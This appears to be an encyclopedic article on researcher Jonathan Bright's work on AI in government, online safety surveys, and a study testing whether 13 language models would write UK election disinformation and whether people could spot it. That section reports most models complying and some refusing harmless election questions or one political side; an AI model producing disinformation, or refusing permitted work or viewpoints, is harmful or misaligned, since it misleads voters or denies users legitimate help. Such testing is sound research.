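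The second idea depends on modelling how spending in one area affects results in another, such as how children's health services affect their performance at school. The article cites research on Colombia suggesting that allocating 10% of public funds better could improve the government's performance against its targets by up to 50%. Politicians would still have to choose the targets.

Margetts and colleagues were most worried about inequality. During the pandemic, more than a million British children and their families lacked an adequate device or internet connection at home, so services that relied on chatbots could leave them out. AI can also reproduce the biases of the people who design it. Margetts and colleagues therefore recommended what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls a "pro-human" direction, in which government uses AI to take over tedious tasks and help staff provide better services,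 rather than to replace staff.

That choice limits the financial savings. If government keeps the same number of staff, 1,200 person-years could shorten queues or allow more attention to difficult cases, but the wage bill would stay the same. The article's other recommendations would cost money. They include a central team of digital experts, a senior digital appointment in every large department, a unit responsible for citizens' internet access, and guidance for staff who already use AI. Bright's earlier research on councils had shown how hard it was for public bodies to fund such investment. Margetts later complained to Pearson that people focus on productivity gains and overlook what government must invest to get them.

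Bright was still enthusiastic, telling Futurescot that he was "bullishly pro-automation" and had never been more optimistic in over ten years of studying digital government. He was encouraged that public servants, who often resented technology imposed from above, seemed to like generative AI, and that government had begun to value its own experts after years of relying on outside suppliers. He gave the example of social workers, who interview people about their care needs and then spend hours writing statutory reports. AI tools could turn a recording of the interview into a report.

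He sometimes made the evidence sound stronger than it was. *Harnessing AI for better public service delivery*, in eolas Magazine, quotes him as saying that nearly a third of respondents in schools used generative AI daily, but the survey found that 30.5% used it at all.

He was more cautious about systems that deal directly with citizens. In Public First's *The Future of Public Services*, he imagined chatbots that guide people through applications and fill in their forms. But he told eolas Magazine that, while setting up a chatbot is easy, ensuring that it always gives the right answer is "incredibly difficult". A social worker can correct a draft report before filing it, but someone asking about a benefit may not know that the answer is wrong. Bright wanted public bodies to assume that AI would sometimes fail and to give people a way to put mistakes right. He also wanted them to tell citizens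 when they were talking to a chatbot, and to make sure that systems worked for vulnerable people as well as the average user. He thought that without such measures the public might reject AI, as it had rejected genetically modified crops.

These conditions do not specify how accurate a system must be before government uses it. In the Futurescot interview, Bright proposed measuring how often AI makes correct decisions and comparing that rate with the existing process, whose failure rate is poorly understood. This is more practical than requiring perfection, because officials make mistakes too. But a chatbot could be more accurate than a call centre on average and still give worse answers to people with unusual circumstances, so public bodies would also need to check who receives wrong answers.

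## Leading online safety research and leaving the Alan Turing Institute

By March 2023, Bright was also Head of Online Safety at the Alan Turing Institute. *Tracking experiences of online harms and attitudes towards online safety interventions* (Enock, Johansson and colleagues, 2023), a report from that month, lists him under both titles. He still held both in 2024, according to MIT Technology Review.

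The Online Safety Team, like Bright's other team, was part of the Public Policy Programme. It studied online hate, harassment, extremism and misinformation, and supplied evidence to policymakers and regulators. According to the institute's description of the team on the website of Ofcom, the communications regulator, some researchers built and tested software that flags and rates toxic content. Others ran the Online Harms Observatory, which mapped how common harmful content was and how it affected people.

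In 2023 Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, which makes platforms responsible for protecting their users from harmful content and puts Ofcom in charge of enforcement. It also requires large platforms to offer safety technology, meaning tools that let users limit what they see or who can reach them. These tools help only if people know about them, use them and get the result they wanted, and researchers had little recent evidence on any of this.

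### Learning the hard way

Bright, Enock and colleagues surveyed 1,067 UK adults in January 2023, before the Act became law, for *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms* (2024). The sample matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Of the respondents, 67% had seen online content they considered harmful, and 31% had received it directly.

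The survey covered seven tools, and more than 80% of respondents had used at least one. The results for five of them show how much the tools differed:

| Tool | Had heard of it | Had used it, among those who had heard of it | Satisfied with the result, among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfollowing | Over 90% | Over 85% | Over 60% |
| Blocking | Over 90% | Over 80% | Over 60% |
| Reporting | 86% | About 60% | 18% |
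| Hiding reactions and replies | 53% | Over 70% | 30–35% |
| Switching off the personalised feed | 40% | Over 70% | 30–35% |

People knew more about tools they could use after something had gone wrong than about tools that might have prevented it. But most of those who had heard of a preventative tool had tried it, so Bright and his co-authors wanted platforms to make these tools easier to find.

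They describe satisfaction as generally low, but that is mainly true of reporting and the feed settings. Blocking takes effect at once, whereas a report achieves nothing unless the platform acts on it. The 18% includes only people who said they were always satisfied, so it leaves out anyone whose reports usually succeeded. Even so, the gap between reporting and blocking is large, and it points to a weakness in any law that requires platforms to provide tools, because a platform could offer an easy-to-find reporting button and still ignore most reports.

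Bright and colleagues found that 60% of people who were aware of reporting had done it at least once. They contrasted this with a 2022 Ofcom survey, in which 20% of users who had come across harmful content reported or flagged it, and suggested that behaviour might be changing quickly. But the surveys measured different things. Ofcom asked what people did in response to harmful content, while the 60% would include someone who had reported a single post years earlier.

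About 26% of respondents had also had at least one piece of content removed by a platform, and 48% of those people appealed. Of those who appealed, 30% were satisfied with the response. The paper gives 278 as the number who appealed, but 26% of the sample is 277 people, so 278 is probably the number who had content removed. In that case, only about 130 people appealed and about 40 were satisfied, too few to say much about how well appeals work.

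The researchers built a separate statistical model of who used each tool, covering only people who had heard of it. The models accounted for respondents' concern about online harm, digital skills, gender, politics, age, education and time on social media. People who had witnessed or received harmful content were more likely to have used the unfollowing, blocking and reporting tools. Bright and colleagues call this "learning the hard way", because it suggests that people turn to safety tools after a bad experience.

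The paper reports that the odds of having used these three tools were between 78% and 144% higher among people who had had a bad experience. Odds are the number of people who had used a tool divided by the number who had not, so the percentage of people who had used it differs by less than these figures suggest. If half of the people without a bad experience had used a tool, their odds would be 1. Odds 144% higher would be 2.44, so about 71% of those with a bad experience would have used it.

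A survey taken at a single moment cannot show that the bad experience came first. Respondents said whether they had ever seen harmful content and whether they had ever used each tool, but not in what order. People who pay close attention to harmful content may both notice and report more of it. Some of the link with reporting is also almost automatic, since people can hardly report a post they have not seen.

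The preventative tools are a better test, because people can use them without having seen anything harmful. People who had received harmful content directly had twice the odds of having adjusted their feed, and slightly more than twice the odds of having hidden reactions or replies. But the researchers found no such link for switching off the personalised feed or limiting who could reply.

The models may also leave out some of the learning, because they exclude everyone who has not heard of a tool. If bad experiences lead people to discover tools, that effect would be hidden. Researchers could establish which came first by surveying the same people repeatedly, or by telling a random half of them about the preventative tools and checking whether that half later saw harmful content less often.

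In the survey, people with better digital skills were more likely to block and unfollow. The survey probably understates this difference, since everyone who took it could complete an online questionnaire and the skills it asked about included sending an email. Women were more likely than men to block and report, even after the researchers allowed for how concerned people were and whether they had seen harmful content.

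### Fear and speaking online

Women may have used these tools more because they faced different kinds of harm, which a general question about "harmful content" would not detect. In June 2023, the team surveyed 1,992 UK adults about 15 specific harms. Florence Enock, a Turing researcher who worked with Bright on both surveys, led the preliminary report, *Understanding gender differences in experiences and concerns surrounding online harms* (Enock, Stevens and colleagues, 2024). The full results are in *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men* (Stevens, Enock and colleagues, 2024).

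Men and women had seen harmful content to a similar extent overall, but women were more afraid of receiving each of the 15 harms. The table shows five of them. Cyberflashing means sending someone sexual images they have not asked for.

| Harm | Women who had seen it in the past year | Men who had seen it in the past year | Women afraid of receiving it | Men afraid of receiving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
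| Misogyny | 53% | 48% | 49% | 14% |
| Hate speech | 57% | 62% | 42% | 25% |
| Threats of physical violence | 27% | 35% | 50% | 32% |
| Cyberflashing | 9% | 9% | 44% | 21% |
| Eating disorder content | 27% | 15% | 29% | 13% |

The survey asked people which harms they had seen and which had been directed at them. Women were more often the targets of misogyny, cyberstalking, cyberflashing and eating disorder content, while men were more often the targets of hate speech, misinformation, trolling and threats of physical violence. The paper's summary mentions only the harms directed more often at women, which makes the overall pattern look more one-sided than it was.

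Women feared threats of physical violence more than men did, even though men received more of them, so fear did not simply follow experience. When Stevens and colleagues asked people where their fears came from, 30% of women and 29% of men named personal experience. The media was the most common answer for both, named by 65% of women and 60% of men. Women were more likely than men to mention a female friend's experience.

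This does not make women's fears unreasonable, because the survey counted how often people had been targeted, not how serious each incident was or whether it might continue offline. A threat from a stranger may also be more frightening to someone who already takes precautions when walking home at night. But men may be less willing to admit fear in a questionnaire, which would exaggerate the difference.

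Women were also less comfortable expressing their views online. Only 23% were comfortable sharing political opinions, compared with almost 40% of men, and 22% were comfortable challenging content they disagreed with, compared with 40% of men. For other opinions, such as views on television or music, the figures were 50% for women and 64% for men.

There was no such gap for photographs. About 23% of both men and women were comfortable sharing pictures of themselves, and the two groups were also almost equally comfortable sharing pictures of friends, family and activities. This pattern fits better with something specific to expressing opinions, such as the hostility they can attract, than with a general reluctance among women to be visible online.

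In the preliminary report, the researchers suggested that fear leads women to censor themselves, but did not test the idea. In the full paper, they compared 12 fears with comfort in seven activities, which required 84 statistical models. People who feared a harm were generally less comfortable taking part, and different fears were linked to discomfort with different activities. For example, people who feared trolling were less comfortable giving opinions, while those who feared cyberstalking were less comfortable sharing photographs.

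The paper's summary states that fear of trolling "significantly decreases comfort expressing opinions", but these models cannot show this. They controlled for gender, age and internet use, but not for interest in politics or confidence in arguing about it, either of which could affect how comfortable people feel expressing opinions. With 84 tests, about four would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if fear had no effect.

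Respondents' own explanations give firmer support. Among those with some fear of receiving harmful content, 59% of women and 41% of men said this fear made them less likely to share opinions. People can misjudge their own motives, but their answers are direct evidence that at least some of them were holding back out of fear.

The Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to produce guidance on reducing harm to women and girls. If the guidance led platforms to remove more abuse, women would benefit directly, but the difference in willingness to speak might persist for some time because many women had learned to expect abuse by reading news reports and hearing from friends, which platforms cannot undo.

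### Election disinformation

Bright's earlier study of the Chinese ambassador's supporters had looked for coordination among accounts, partly through the phrases they shared. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could make that evidence less useful because they can express the same message in many different ways. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would write election disinformation and whether people could recognise it. Angus Williams, who led the study, was a data scientist on Bright's team and also worked on the Online Harms Observatory, according to the Alan Turing Institute.

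The team tested 13 models released between February 2019 and April 2024. They gave each one 2,200 requests for material that could serve a disinformation campaign in Britain, about either voting arrangements or members of parliament. They also asked 50 ordinary questions about elections, to see whether cautious models would refuse those too. The team used GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the 13, to sort all the answers, including its own, into those that complied, refused outright, avoided the point or made no sense.

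Only three models, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, refused more than 10% of the requests in either category. Even when they did not refuse, older models often gave incoherent or evasive answers, and the five oldest accounted for 83.5% of all such answers.

The three cautious models also refused more often when asked to write in a right-wing voice than in a left-wing one. They refused requests about women MPs more often than those about men, and requests about Labour MPs more often than those about Conservatives. Williams and colleagues warned that refusing to write from one political viewpoint could damage public trust in AI.

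They wrote in their summary that the models that refused malicious requests also refused harmless ones. But in their detailed results, Gemini 1.0 Pro refused some of the malicious requests and still answered the ordinary election questions. This suggests that a model can be more careful about disinformation and remain useful to voters.

Many of the requests looked innocent on their own, such as one for a short complaint about a news story, and the researchers did not argue that models should have refused every request. The harm would come from using the answers together to deceive people, and they doubted that a model could reliably detect this from a single request. They thought AI companies and social media platforms were better placed to look for patterns of misuse, which is also how Bright and his colleagues had found the network around the ambassador.

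For the second half of the study, they recruited 2,340 people in three experiments between March and June 2024. Each participant saw four sets of 30 short texts. In every set, a single model had written 15 and people had written the other 15, and the participant judged which were which. The researchers then calculated a score they called humanness:

humanness = AI-written texts judged to be human ÷ all judgements of AI-written texts

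Nine of the 13 models scored above 50%. The highest scores were 62% for Llama 3 and 59% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the two oldest models scored lowest. Participants' age, gender, education and politics made little difference to their judgements.

On average, participants judged texts by Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to be human-written more often than they did texts that people had written. This is a stronger result than a score above 50%, which does not by itself show that people could not tell the difference. If participants judged 55% of a model's texts to be human-written but 75% of the texts that people wrote, they would still be recognising some of the AI's work.

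The models did worse on local voting arrangements, averaging 44%, than on members of parliament, where they averaged 53% for left-wing texts and 48% for right-wing ones. All the participants in the voting experiment lived in London, and the story was about their own local elections. Neither Llama 3 nor Gemini outscored the human writers in that experiment, so local knowledge may have given readers some protection.

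In other ways the experiments probably made AI writing easier to spot than it would be online. Participants knew that some of the texts came from AI, and they saw many by the same model, so they could notice repeated phrases. But the human texts came from another research team rather than from ordinary voters or professional propagandists, so it is unclear how the models would have compared with either.

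The study also did not test whether anyone believed the texts or would have voted differently because of them. The researchers estimated that one of the best models could write a month's supply of fake news articles for 30 cents, compared with about $4,500 from a commercial writing service. But a campaign also needs an audience, and cheaper writing would not have brought one to the accounts that promoted the Chinese ambassador, which had few genuine followers.

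These results describe models that are now long out of date, and the version published in PLOS ONE in March 2025 used the same 13 models. Newer research has tested AI models as readers instead of people. Given the result reported in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), a platform could detect AI writing that its users would miss. That would not be enough to identify disinformation, because many people use AI to write honest posts, and people can write false ones without it.

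### The turn to defence

The institute's priorities changed in 2025. In July, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to its chair asking for defence and national security to become central to its work. The government wanted Britain to have its own AI capabilities in these fields, and Kyle warned that the government could review the institute's long-term funding.

In August, the Guardian reported that about 50 staff were at risk of redundancy and that the institute was closing projects on online safety. Staff had also complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They criticised the institute's leadership and internal culture, and warned that the institute could collapse if the government withdrew funding.

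A focus on security could have included some of the Online Safety Team's work, since foreign influence campaigns and election disinformation are security problems as well as online harms. The surveys of blocking tools and of women's willingness to speak would have been harder to justify as security research, although both addressed problems that Parliament had just asked Ofcom to deal with.

By November 2026, Bright was affiliated with pattrn.ai. A paper on AI in the public sector by Esnaashari and colleagues lists the company as his only affiliation. His four co-authors all still list the Turing's Public Policy Programme, and one of them, Tvesha Sippy, who had also worked on the gender and disinformation studies, lists pattrn.ai as well. The paper does not include a date or reason for Bright's move, and the timing alone does not show that his departure was connected to the redundancies.
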